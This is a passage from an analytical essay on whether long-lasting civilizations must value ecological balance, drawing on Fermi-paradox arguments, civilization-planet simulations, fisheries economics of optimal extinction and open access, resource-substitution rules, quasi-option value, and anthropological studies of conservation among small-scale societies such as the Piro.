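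This strongly supports a limit on growth. If a civilization started from our energy use and stayed on a planet like Earth for a million years, its energy use couldn't have grown by more than about 0.0009% a year on average. But the limit is on energy use, and a society can obey it without ecological balance in any of the three senses. For example, a society could cut down every forest and empty the seas, and its waste heat would still stop rising if it then held its energy use constant.

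### Why nobody has seen another civilization

If intelligent life is common, some civilizations have probably had time to spread through the galaxy, yet nobody has found a sign of any. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. The galaxy's disk is around 10 billion years old, and a civilization could cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years if its ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and founded colonies that sent out more ships.

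Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth, or any growth fast enough to fill the galaxy by now, may be unsustainable for intelligent civilizations. Those that grew this fast would have collapsed or slowed down. Others may have grown slowly from the start, as some human societies have, and not reached us yet. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) agrees with their criticism that the paradox depends on a distorted view of human history as one expansion after another.

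Haqq-Misra and Baum claim that the silence makes it more likely that humanity must switch to sustainable development to avoid collapse, but they don't think it proves this. An asteroid could destroy a civilization however it lived, the limits to growth might lie beyond the home planet, and endless growth might be possible even if nobody has managed it.

Our failure to see other civilizations is evidence that fast growth always fails, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that fast growth always fails and that it sometimes succeeds. If it always fails, we are certain to see nobody. If it sometimes succeeds, we might still have an 80% chance of seeing nobody, because civilizations could be rare. Seeing nobody then raises the probability that fast growth always fails from 50% to only about 56%.

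*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that sustainability can't explain why we see no alien civilizations without much stronger assumptions. Either every civilization must fail before it launches any colony ships, or every long-lived one must decline to launch them forever. The second assumption has no obvious connection with sustainability, since a galaxy could fill with colonies that each lived within their ecological limits.

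*Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) uses the lack of detected signals from other civilizations to estimate how long civilizations last. If intelligent life is common, its calculations give technological civilizations a maximum lifespan of about 5,000 years under the most optimistic assumptions. This figure is an upper bound, not a prediction. If intelligent life is rare, the lack of signals is very weak evidence of how long it lasts and no evidence of what it values.

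### Models of a planet and its population

Since there are no other civilizations to study, some researchers simulate them. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) treats a civilization and its planet as a single system. The population consumes a resource that helps it grow, but using the resource changes the planet in ways that harm the population. Two of its three models add a second resource, which affects the planet to a different degree.

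Depending on the settings, the population settles at a steady level, booms and then partly dies off, or collapses towards zero. The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse*, an account of the study for the public, adds a case where the population switches to the less damaging resource but still collapses because the planet has already changed too much.

Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, add a more realistic climate and assume that civilizations get their energy by burning fuel. Their model has four main rules:

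- The amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises in proportion to the population.
- Carbon dioxide also serves as a measure of technology, so the birth rate rises with it. Every extra 30 parts per million adds as much to the growth rate as the population had at the start.
- Warming raises the death rate in proportion to its square. Warming of 5 °C cancels the original growth rate, and 10 °C does four times as much harm.
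- The planet can support at most 20 billion people.

Savitch and colleagues tuned the model to match Earth's population and temperature since 1820, then varied the planet's orbit and atmosphere. On one planet slightly farther from its star than Earth is from the Sun, the population peaks at 10.5 billion and halves over the next two centuries. On another planet, closer to its star and with very little carbon dioxide at the start, the climate is so sensitive that the population peaks at about a thousandth of what the planet could support. Across most of the conditions they consider suitable for complex life, warming stops the population from growing before it reaches the planet's capacity.

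However, the model's populations never respond to the damage, and nothing removes carbon dioxide from the air, so the temperature can stop rising only when nobody is left. Savitch and colleagues acknowledge this, because they were studying how often such a crisis begins, not whether a civilization could manage it. Their results can't show that civilizations collapse if they fail to value balance, because the model doesn't include values.

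People have argued about models of this kind since *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used computer simulations to warn of economic collapse. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) summarizes the debate. Critics say that a model with hundreds of variables and thousands of parameters can't make robust long-term predictions. Defenders reply that most runs end in collapse even when the assumptions vary. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a particular choice of numbers, but all the runs could still share a mistake in the equations.

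*Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017) gives a more general reason to expect other civilizations to have had similar trouble. The laws of thermodynamics are the same everywhere, so any civilization that uses a lot of energy will affect its planet. Even if all civilizations face this problem, they may solve it for different reasons. In the 2018 model, for example, a population avoids collapse by switching to a cleaner resource in time. Real people might switch because they love their planet, or because the cleaner resource has become cheaper.

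### Burnout or a turn to stability

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) argues that civilizations either collapse or give up growth. It starts from research that found that wages, patents and crime in cities increase faster than population. If output is proportional to population raised to the power 1.2, a city ten times as large produces about 16 times as much.

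A population that grows in proportion to this output grows faster and faster. If we ignore the cost of maintaining the existing population, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 87 and the third 76. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 770 years. No real population can become infinite, so before then the city must collapse or find an innovation that puts it on a new growth curve. The new curve leads to another crisis, which arrives sooner the larger the population is.

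Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a global city with the same problem. Eventually crises would come faster than people could innovate, and civilization would collapse or shrink. They call this asymptotic burnout. The alternative is a homeostatic awakening, in which a civilization understands where it is heading and puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. It would have to both understand this and discover how to change course before burnout.

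Wong and Bartlett admit that patterns of life on Earth are the only evidence yet for their hypothesis, and that cities may be a quirk of our planet. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, doubt that a pattern found in cities applies to whole civilizations. Governments can learn from each other's crises and regulate growth in ways that cities can't. Even among cities the pattern varies, since one study found that crime in Indian cities rises more slowly than population. Jackson and Criado-Perez also argue that the historical collapses Wong and Bartlett cite were local, and that neighbours and successors took over much of what was left. They think some civilizations may continue to grow.

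If growth means using more energy, a civilization that stays on one planet cannot grow forever, because its waste heat would eventually overheat the planet. But growth could slow gradually as energy became harder to get, without a sudden awakening. Even a civilization that did awaken would not necessarily care about ecosystems. Wong and Bartlett's civilization puts its own stability and well-being first, and it could pursue these on a planet of farms and reservoirs.

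### Staying within limits without valuing balance

The evidence so far gives some support to the claim that lasting civilizations stay within ecological limits. It doesn't support the claim that they value balance, because a society can stay within limits for many other reasons.

A small population could keep a civilization within ecological limits even if its members didn't value those limits. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, predicts that the human population will peak later this century and collapse within 500 years, and suggests the same may happen to civilizations elsewhere. He expects the decline to end in extinction, but a population that fell and then levelled off at a few million could live within almost any planet's limits. Its members might have had few children because they preferred to do other things.

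Force could also keep a society within ecological limits. Cairns expects harsh penalties for unsustainable practices, and would rather people impose them than nature. Such penalties could work even if everyone subject to them resented them and the officials enforcing them cared only about keeping their jobs. Slow technology would also limit what a society takes, without any enforcement, as simple tools do for a small band.

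Some civilizations may survive by luck. One of the simulated planets in the study by Savitch and colleagues starts with about 24,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, 85 times Earth's preindustrial level. Burning fuel there makes little difference to the climate, so the population nearly reaches the planet's capacity before warming matters, though such air would be dangerous for animals like Earth's. Wong and Bartlett concede that a civilization might reach stability by accident, for example if people became so absorbed in virtual worlds that they lost interest in expansion.

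A species can even last while repeatedly exceeding ecological limits. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) suggests that technological civilization may alternate between periods of activity and dormancy. A species that rebuilt its cities after every collapse could survive for a very long time while repeating the same mistakes.

People can protect something because they need it. Wong and Bartlett cite the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as a case of humanity recognizing a crisis and changing course. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, so anyone who wants to avoid skin cancer has a reason to support the ban, even if they don't think the upper atmosphere matters for its own sake.

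In *Environmental ethics in outer space*, Owe explicitly links a civilization's survival to its values. Owe reads the Sustainability Solution as implying that a civilization must stay within the carrying capacity of its ecosystem to survive. Because Western ethics treats humans as separate from nature and superior to it, Owe thinks people are unlikely to survive for long beyond Earth unless they adopt a more ecocentric view, which gives weight to ecosystems as well as to people. Owe's example of how values might change in space is a worm on Mars, which would be precious to the first settlers. But the settlers would need worms to make soil, so the example shows only that they would value worms highly as tools.

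A defender of the survival argument could reply that restraint is fragile unless people value ecological balance for its own sake. Penalties lapse, technology improves and luck runs out, but people who value balance will hold back even when they could get away with taking more. Small differences in risk matter over long periods. A society with a 0.1% chance of ruining itself each century has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. If valuing balance cut the risk to 0.001%, the chance would be about 90%. Nearly all very old civilizations might then value balance, even if few civilizations did at first.

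This is the best version of the argument, and it would make the value likely, though not certain, among survivors. But it depends on the claim that valuing balance for its own sake reduces the risk more than anything else does, which nobody has the evidence to show. Good instruments and a strong desire to survive might reduce it just as much. Valuing ecosystems for their own sake could also be dangerous. For example, people who refused to interfere with a wild forest might let a disease spread from it that kills them all. Two further questions are when an agent benefits from preserving what it depends on, and what lasting human societies actually valued.

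### Leaving the planet or replacing its ecosystems

A planet's limits apply only to civilizations that stay on it. Balbi and Lingam count expansion into space as a third path, besides extinction and an end to growth, because a civilization could produce its energy and release its heat there.

Expanding into space would allow growth to continue for less time than we might expect. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and energy use growing by 2% a year from today's level would match that in about 1,540 years. Other stars wouldn't help for long, because nothing travels faster than light. If a civilization spread at the speed of light in every direction, then after $t$ years the volume it had reached would be growing by $3/t$ a year, which is less than 2% after the first 150 years.

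So exponential growth has to end in space too, but expansion can continue more slowly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that automated industry could spread slowly and quietly between the stars, and that this may be the rational form of sustainable expansion. Such a civilization might survive even if it ruined every planet it used, as long as it always reached the next source of materials in time.

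Growth of 1% a year could make a civilization's home planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years, but moving elsewhere could take much longer. Balbi and Lingam report estimates of up to 100,000 years for making another planet habitable, and of about 100,000 years for reaching the nearest stars with chemical rockets. Unless it could live in artificial habitats, a civilization would have to slow down and look after its planet for a long time before it left. This gives it a reason to keep the planet in good condition, but only as a place to live until it can leave.

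A civilization can also stay on its home planet and replace what its ecosystems do for it. Balbi and Lingam mention giant sunshades, which would offset waste heat by blocking some of the sunlight. If energy use grew 2% a year, blocking more sunlight each year could prevent any warming from waste heat for about 440 years. By then no sunlight would reach the planet, and machines would supply all the warmth. Anyone still alive would eat food grown under lamps or made in factories. With no sunlight left to block, one more doubling of energy use, which takes 35 years, would heat the planet to about 70 °C.

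Replacement therefore doesn't remove the limit on growth. But if the civilization stopped growing just before the sky went dark, it might last as long as its fuel, on a planet with no wild plants. It would have stayed within the one limit heat imposes while destroying nearly everything people usually mean by ecological balance.

### Whether intelligence helps a species to last

The survival argument assumes that some intelligent species last. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence, the flexible kind that humans have, helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for around 3 billion years.

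Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. About three quarters of all species died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, and the survivors tended to have small bodies and broad diets, or to live in burrows or water. Researchers who study these events don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Among living mammals, species with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, though in birds a larger brain helps individuals live longer.

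Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' survival, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. This claim is probably too strong. Wong and Bartlett point out that early photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which was then a toxic gas. The microbes responsible changed the atmosphere more than people have, without plans or technology.

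The comparison with horseshoe crabs is also weaker evidence than it seems, as Klotz partly admits. We know about the ancient lineages because they survived, and many equally simple ones did not. Humans are the only species with general intelligence of this kind, and 300,000 years is too short a time to judge whether it helps a species survive. Klotz concludes only that this is an open question.

The longest-lasting lineages on Earth have no views about knowledge or ecological balance, so survival doesn't require valuing either. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer universal values from what survives. A defender of the inference can restrict it to intelligent beings, but then the only evidence is one species, which hasn't lasted long.

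Klotz thinks the best objection is that an intelligent species might prevent its own extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, which no horseshoe crab could do. Deflecting an asteroid would require accurate knowledge of its path, so the objection supports knowledge as a means of survival. It offers less support for ecological balance, since people could deflect an asteroid without caring about any other species.

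## When it pays an agent to exhaust or to preserve its environment

An agent that depends on a forest or a shoal of fish has a reason to look after it, but sometimes the agent would gain more by using it up. Economists have worked out when each policy benefits the agent more, mostly by studying fisheries. Their basic models leave out any love of nature, which makes them useful for seeing how far an agent's other wants would lead it towards ecological balance.

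### Fish in the lake or money in the bank

Imagine a lake that can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. A few fish produce few young, and in a full lake deaths cancel out births, so the stock grows fastest somewhere in between. The usual model of this is logistic growth, in which a stock of $x$ tonnes grows each year by

$$F(x) = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the lake can support, and $r$ is the growth rate of a very small stock. If $r$ is 5%, then 100 tonnes of fish grow by 4.5 tonnes a year, 500 tonnes by 12.5, and 900 tonnes by 4.5 again. An agent that catches exactly the growth can keep fishing forever at any of these levels, so a rule against taking more than nature renews does not determine how many fish to keep in the lake.

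Suppose that one agent owns the lake, that catching fish costs nothing, and that the lake is full. The owner can catch some of the fish at once and then take each year's growth from the rest. How many it should leave depends on its discount rate $d$, the yearly rate at which it counts later benefits for less than present ones. Leaving one more tonne changes every later year's catch by $F'(x)$, the slope of the growth curve, which is worth $F'(x)/d$ tonnes today. The owner should keep catching fish until this value has risen to one tonne, because a tonne caught now is worth exactly that. Since $F'(x) = r(1 - 2x/K)$, the best stock is

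$$x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{r}\right).$$

The table adds the first big catch to the present value of all the later ones, in tonnes.

| Fish left in the lake | Catch in each later year | Total value at a discount rate of 2% | Total value at a discount rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5 | 1,125 | 750 |
| 300 | 10.5 | 1,225 | 910 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1,125 | 990 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

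With a discount rate of 2%, the owner does best by keeping 300 tonnes of fish, or 30% of the lake's capacity, and with a rate of 5% or more, by catching every fish. Even an owner that doesn't discount the future at all keeps only half the lake's capacity. Patience can therefore lead an agent to use a resource no faster than it regenerates, but not to leave an ecosystem as it was.

Even a patient owner can have a high discount rate. In *Optimal management of renewable resources* (Diekert, 2013), the owner compares leaving a fish in the sea with catching it and investing the money. A perfectly patient owner that could sell all 1,000 tonnes and earn 5% a year on the proceeds would receive the value of 50 tonnes every year, four times the most the lake could sustainably yield. Rising prices give the owner a reason to keep more fish. If the price rose by 3% a year, an owner with a discount rate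 of 5% should keep as many fish as one with a rate of 2% and a constant price.

Danger raises the discount rate as well. An agent with a 1% chance of dying each year has reason to value next year's benefits about 1% less, unless it cares about what happens after its death. So agents in greater danger can have less reason to preserve things, including those that would make them safer.

The decision also depends on how fast the resource can grow. An owner with a discount rate of 5% would exhaust a stock that can grow by only 4% a year, but would keep one that can grow by 50% a year at 45% of its carrying capacity. An owner who leaves a stock alone may also just be waiting to harvest it. Upmann and Gromov, in *The structure of optimal solutions for harvesting a renewable resource*, find that an optimal policy can take only three forms, one of which is to take nothing for a while and then harvest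 as hard as possible. A civilization that planned to leave its planet on a fixed date might treat its forests this way.

The formula assumes that a tonne of fish is worth the same no matter how many tonnes the owner catches at once. This is reasonable if the owner can sell the fish abroad, but islanders who can't sell or store them would soon have more than they could eat. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop this assumption and find that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is still optimal, but only if the stock starts small.

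### Clark on profitable extinction

In 1962 the economists Crutchfield and Zellner concluded that a private owner would never reduce a fish stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, however high its discount rate. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) describes how the mathematician Colin Clark overturned this conclusion in two 1973 articles. He showed that a rational owner could deliberately drive a stock to the brink of extinction. If the cost of catching a fish doesn't depend on how many are left, doing so is the owner's best policy whenever the discount rate is higher than the stock's growth rate and even the last fish sells for more than it costs to catch.

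Fish usually become harder to find as their numbers fall. In this case Clark's condition is stricter, and the discount rate must be more than twice the growth rate. To see why, suppose the last few fish only just repay the cost of catching them. If this tiny stock doubles, the profit on each fish also doubles, because the fish are easier to find. The value of the stock therefore grows at twice the rate of the fish, and only a discount rate above that makes waiting pointless. Lozada (2019) points out in *Notes on Fisheries Economics* that Clark's conditions prove the stock can't settle at any level above zero, but don't rule out a stock that rises and falls forever.

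For many species, catching the last few would cost far more than they are worth. Suppose fish from the lake sell for 1 unit of money per tonne, and catching a tonne costs 100 units divided by the number of tonnes in the lake. Catching a tonne then costs 0.25 units when the lake holds 400 tonnes and 1 unit when it holds 100. The table compares the best stock with the stock under free harvesting.

| Owner's discount rate | Best stock if catching is free (tonnes) | Best stock with these costs (tonnes) |
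|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 550 |
| 2% | 300 | 400 |
| 5% | 0 | 250 |
| 10% | 0 | 163 |
| So high that only today counts | 0 | 100 |

With these costs, even the least patient owner leaves 100 tonnes in the lake. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, argues more generally that if the cost of catching rises without limit as a stock shrinks, extinction is never optimal, even for a species that grows very slowly. But Sinn notes that this may not hold for animals that stay in groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy. Diekert explains that when a perfectly schooling fish becomes rarer, its schools occupy less of the sea but are just as dense, so a boat that finds one catches as much as before.

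In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn challenged Clark's conclusion with data on two kinds of Pacific tuna, Australian tiger prawns and Australian orange roughy. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), they found that fishing would start to lose money long before any of these stocks ran out. Once the stocks had recovered to the most profitable level, boats would need 20 to 30% less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch. An owner that wanted only profit would therefore leave more fish in the sea than the largest sustainable catch requires.

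In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) argued that the fear of extinction under private ownership has some basis. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied in a comment that one cannot presume extinction, even if the stock grows slowly and the discount rate is much higher.

This dispute depends partly on how much the catch grows when the amount of fishing and the number of fish both double. Munro and Sumaila explain that if the catch more than doubles, it is never best to fish the stock to extinction, whatever the discount rate. Otherwise, extinction is best under some combination of prices, costs and discount rates. Sinn expects the catch to more than double in most cases, because twice as many fishers would be fishing the same stretch of sea, with twice as many fish per square mile. But for one of the four fisheries, Grafton and colleagues' own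 estimates implied that the catch would exactly double.

### When anyone can fish

Most wild fish have no single owner. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) traces most overfishing to this, and Diekert notes that the Danish economist Warming had described the mechanism in 1911.

Suppose the lake with harvest costs contains 400 tonnes of fish, the best stock for an owner with a discount rate of 2%. Each tonne sells for 1 unit and costs a quarter of a unit to catch. If anyone may fish, this profit attracts more boats until the stock has fallen to 100 tonnes, where a tonne costs as much to catch as it sells for. The lake then yields 4.5 tonnes a year instead of 12, and the yearly profit falls from 9 units to zero. A fisher who foresees this can't prevent it by catching less, because others will catch most of what she leaves.

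The open lake ends up with the same 100 tonnes that an owner would leave if it cared only about today. The fishers may be very patient, but open access gives them a reason to fish as if they had no interest in the future. Every fisher may want a full lake and still help to empty it, whereas the societies in the previous section stay within ecological limits without valuing balance.

Open access can also wipe out a species even when hunting it to the last animal would be unprofitable. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, finds that extinction depends only on how the smallest population that can sustain itself compares with the smallest worth exploiting. If the fish in the lake needed a stock of at least 150 tonnes to breed successfully, fishing would still be profitable below that level, and the remaining fish would die out.

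A government can limit fishing, but it has to catch people who exceed the limit. Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, model a government whose heaviest penalty is to take away a cheat's right to fish. Suppose that a fisher who obeys the rules earns 10 units a year more than in any other job, that cheating would bring in another 20, and that inspectors catch a cheat with a probability of 20% a year. If the fisher's discount rate and yearly chance of dying add up to 5%, the right to fish is worth 10/0.05 = 200 units. Cheating then costs an average of 40 units a year in lost rights, more than the 20 it brings in. If they add up to 15%, the right is worth only about 67 units and the average loss is about 13 units a year, so cheating pays.

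Copeland and Taylor conclude that some countries never escape open access, namely those with many short-lived users, a sl-growing resource, and a government with little power to punish. Elsewhere, a higher price for fish can lead to better protection because it makes losing the right to fish a heavier penalty. Communities can also make and enforce their own rules. An agent's patience does little for a shared resource unless something stops other agents from taking what that agent leaves.

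### Caring about descendants, or about fish

So far the agents have wanted fish only for their own use. *Sustainable fisheries management* (Ekeland, Sumaila and Pareja, 2011) considers people who also give some weight to the benefits of those not yet born. It finds that such people should lower their discount rate by the share of the population that new births replace each year. In one example, one person in forty is new each year, so a discount rate of 4% falls to 1.5%. In the lake where harvesting costs nothing, this would raise the best stock from 100 tonnes to 350.

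The discount rate in Ekeland and colleagues' model changes over time, so a later generation may want to abandon the plan that seemed best to an earlier one. A smoker who resolves today to quit tomorrow has a similar problem. They therefore look for a policy that no generation would gain by departing from while it is in charge, and the lower discount rate belongs to that policy.

People may also value the mere existence of a species. Munro and Sumaila point out that private owners usually give this value little weight, since everyone can enjoy the species' existence whether or not they pay. Suppose, though, that the owner of the lake values having 100 tonnes of fish alive for a year as much as catching 3 tonnes. If catching is free, the owner should subtract 3 percentage points from its discount rate, so an owner with a rate of 5% would keep 300 tonnes instead of none. If it valued having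 those 100 tonnes alive as much as catching 10 tonnes, it should never fish.

Of the three readings of ecological balance, valuing ecosystems for their own sake is the most likely to keep the lake full of fish. But this value is an input to the calculation, like the price of fish and the interest rate, and the calculation doesn't show why an agent without this value should acquire it.

### Replacing nature with machines

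An agent that preserves a resource only for its benefits has less reason to preserve it if something else would provide the same benefits. Hamilton (1995) recounts that the economist Robert Solow proved in 1974 that, under certain assumptions, a society using up a finite resource such as oil can keep its standard of living from ever falling. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1976), the economist John Hartwick showed that the society can do so by investing all its rents from the resource, meaning what the resource earns beyond the cost of extracting it, in machines and other made capital.

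We can see how this works in a simple economy with a constant population. Its yearly output $Q$ depends on its capital $k$ and on the amount $R$ of the resource it uses that year:

$$Q = k^a R^b.$$

If extraction costs nothing, income from the resource is a share $b$ of output. The society invests that share and consumes the rest. As capital $k$ grows, the amount of the resource needed each year to keep output constant falls in proportion to $k^{-a/b}$. It never reaches zero, but if $a$ is greater than $b$, it shrinks fast enough that the total over all future years is finite.

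For example, let $a$ be 0.3 and $b$ be 0.1, and let the society start with capital worth three years' output. It adds one thirtieth of the original capital every year, so its capital doubles in 30 years. It then needs an eighth as much of the resource as at the start. Over all time, it uses as much of the resource as 15 years at the original rate would take, so a society with 15 years' supply of oil could go on consuming the same amount of goods forever.

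This result depends on the strong assumptions that the machines never wear out and that enough of them can reduce the need for oil to almost nothing. Capital must also contribute more to output than the resource does ($a > b$), or no finite supply would be enough. The goal of a constant standard of living is itself an ethical choice, and an agent that cares little about its descendants has no reason to adopt it. Hamilton calls the goal Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, because it means judging a policy by how the worst-off generation fares.

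Hartwick (1978), in *Investing returns from depleting renewable resource stocks and intergenerational equity*, extends the rule to renewable resources. On this version, a society can run down its fish and forests without making later generations poorer, provided it invests what it earns from them. If it consumes the earnings instead, later generations are poorer. The rule restricts how much a society consumes but does not limit how much of nature it may replace.

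The main reply is that some natural systems have no substitute. Suppose every unit of output needs at least a tenth of a tonne of some ore. A society with 100 tonnes can then produce at most 1,000 units, however many machines it builds. If a society needs fertile soil or a stable climate in the same way, it has to preserve them.

How much of nature is like this depends partly on technology. Humans can't yet replace the climate, but the previous section described a civilization that grew its food under lamps after blocking out its sun. Better technology therefore weakens the practical case for preserving ecosystems, unless the substitutes are likely to break down or need more upkeep than the originals did. A society also can't easily tell in advance which parts of nature it can do without.

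### Waiting before an irreversible step

The strongest case for preservation starts from this uncertainty. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) consider irreversible development when people may later learn more about what it would destroy.

Suppose an agent can build on a wild habitat now for a gain of 10 units, or later for a gain of 8. The habitat will prove to be worth 30 units with a probability of 0.3, perhaps because one of its plants contains a useful drug, and otherwise it will prove to be worth nothing. If the agent preserves the habitat and never learns which, it can expect 0.3 × 30 = 9 units, so building now seems better. But if it will learn the answer before it has to decide, it can keep the habitat if it is valuable and build if it isn't. Waiting is then worth

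$$0.3 \times 30 + 0.7 \times 8 = 14.6.$$

The agent should wait, even though the habitat will probably turn out to be worthless. Good's theorem also favours learning before choosing, but learning can't improve the choice of an agent that has already built on the habitat. Here, the chance to learn raises the value of preservation from 9 to 14.6 units, and economists call this difference of 5.6 the quasi-option value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that it differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In this example, that value is only 14.6 − 10 = 4.6, because an agent that couldn't learn anything would build at once and get 10.

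With learning, preserving the habitat is better than building now if the chance that it is valuable is above one in eleven, compared with one in three without learning. The argument is unusually general because the agent doesn't need to love nature, or even to think that the habitat is probably useful.

According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. An agent that could easily rebuild the habitat would have little reason to wait. The OECD also notes that the costs of an investment can be irreversible, as with a fishing fleet that has no other use. Waiting can also close off an option. In the example, if the chance to build would disappear after this year, waiting would be worth only 9 units, and the agent should build now. Waiting is better as long as building later would still bring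 in more than about 1.4 units.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume the information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. But if the agent could learn what it needs only by digging up part of the habitat, the chance to learn would be a reason to dig. The agent might then do best to develop one corner and leave the rest.

The agent's patience also matters. Suppose the answer arrives later than the agent expected, delaying both possible gains. At a discount rate of 5%, an extra eight years would reduce the value of waiting to less than 10 units. At 2%, it would take 20 years.

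An agent may also be unsure what it or its descendants will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation, and under certain conditions has the same effect as a lower discount rate. People who don't care about a forest today might therefore keep it in case their grandchildren do, but only if they want their grandchildren's wishes to be met.

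In the example, the agent still destroys the habitat seven times in ten, after learning that the habitat is worthless. The agent would have reason to preserve the habitat for longer if each discovery raised new questions that it could answer only by studying the living habitat. But an agent that could record everything it might ever want to know, such as the genes of every species, would no longer have this reason to delay destroying the habitat.

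### The facts the ecological principle depends on

An agent that wants nature only as a means has more reason to preserve a resource when its discount rate is low compared with the resource's growth rate, and when taking the last of the resource is costly. The agent must also be able to keep others from taking what it leaves. A cheap and reliable substitute would remove most of its reason to preserve the resource, while a chance of learning something important before an irreversible choice would give it a reason to wait.

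None of these facts follows from the concept of an agent. Even if reason forbids impatience, as a philosopher might argue and Hume would deny, a perfectly patient agent can still face danger, have a better investment elsewhere, or share its lake with strangers. So whether an agent has a reason to use nature no faster than it regenerates depends on where it lives and who its neighbours are, as well as on what it wants.

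The reason to pause before destroying something irreplaceable depends less on circumstances. It applies to agents with very different goals, provided they might learn something relevant and would lose little by waiting. But like the argument from counting goals, it supports only delay.

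## Whether sustainable human societies valued ecological balance

Some societies have fished the same reefs or grazed the same pastures for centuries. If they lasted because they valued ecological balance, that would be some evidence that other lasting societies value it too. But a society can stay within ecological limits for other reasons, so we need to know what its people did, why they did it and what effect it had.

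### What counts as conservation

In *Conservation and Subsistence in Small-Scale Societies*, Smith and Wishnie (2000) count a practice as conservation only if it prevents or reduces resource depletion, local species loss or habitat damage, and is designed to do so. They apply these two criteria to societies that govern themselves in one or a few communities and have at most a few thousand members.

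The first criterion excludes reverence that has no effect, since people can honour an animal and still wipe it out. The second excludes accidental restraint. For example, some anthropologists believed that the !Kung San of southern Africa limited their hunting to protect the supply of game. A 1983 study found that the !Kung took less than 1% of the local large herbivores by weight, when they could have taken 10 to 20% sustainably. Smith and Wishnie think they probably didn't hunt more because hunting with their weapons brought in too little meat to justify the effort.

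A practice can also count as "designed" under the second criterion if it spread because the groups that followed it prospered, even if their members only wanted to please spirits. So a society can conserve resources without valuing ecological balance. Even deliberate conservation doesn't show that people value ecosystems for their own sake, since the owner of a lake may leave fish in it just to catch more later.

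Smith and Wishnie conclude that deliberate conservation is rare, especially of large game. In a survey they cite, only 5% of 122 cases included reports of people holding back from a harvest. They found more examples involving plants, such as Native Americans who irrigated wild grasses and scattered seeds. This difference makes economic sense because people can often come back for a root they leave in the ground, while a neighbour may shoot the deer that a hunter spares.

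The 5% figure counts only what observers wrote down. Berkes, Colding and Folke (2000), in *Rediscovery of Traditional Ecological Knowledge as Adaptive Management*, point out that researchers without training in ecology may not recognize what a practice does for an ecosystem. Smith and Wishnie also admit that almost none of the practices that seem designed to conserve have been documented well enough to tell whether they worked. The survey therefore shows that well-documented conservation is rare, but conservation itself may be more common.

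### Hunters in the Peruvian Amazon

In *Testing the “ecologically noble savage” hypothesis*, the anthropologist Michael Alvard (1993) tested for conservation by observing hunters among the Piro, who hunt and farm in the rainforest of south-eastern Peru. He counted a hunting decision as conservation if it reduced the immediate harvest but made the harvest more sustainable, and used this definition to derive two rival predictions about the Piro.

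Foraging theory assumes that hunters maximize their short-term harvest, so it predicts that they will pursue an animal whenever the chase is likely to bring in more meat per hour than continuing to search. Suppose a hunter who averages 1.4 kg of meat an hour meets a spider monkey, and a half-hour chase would give him an even chance of getting 8 kg. The chase would yield an average of 8 kg an hour, so the theory predicts that he will pursue the monkey. A hunter trying to conserve the species would let it go if the local population was vulnerable.

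Alvard found that the Piro showed no restraint towards species vulnerable to overhunting and local extinction. Their hunting choices were consistent with foraging theory.

*Shotguns and sustainable hunting in the Neotropics* (Alvard, 1995) compares the Piro village of Diamante with Yomiwato, a Machiguenga village inside a national park that bans shotguns and commercial hunting. Researchers spent 16 months with the Piro and 7 with the Machiguenga, following hunters into the forest and asking households every three days what they had killed.

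| | Diamante (Piro) | Yomiwato (Machiguenga) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 247 | 99 |
| Main hunting weapon | Shotgun | Bow |
| Meat per hour of hunting with that weapon | 1.37 kg | 0.10 kg (only 16 hunts) |
| Meat per person per day, leaving out young children | 247 g | 244 g |
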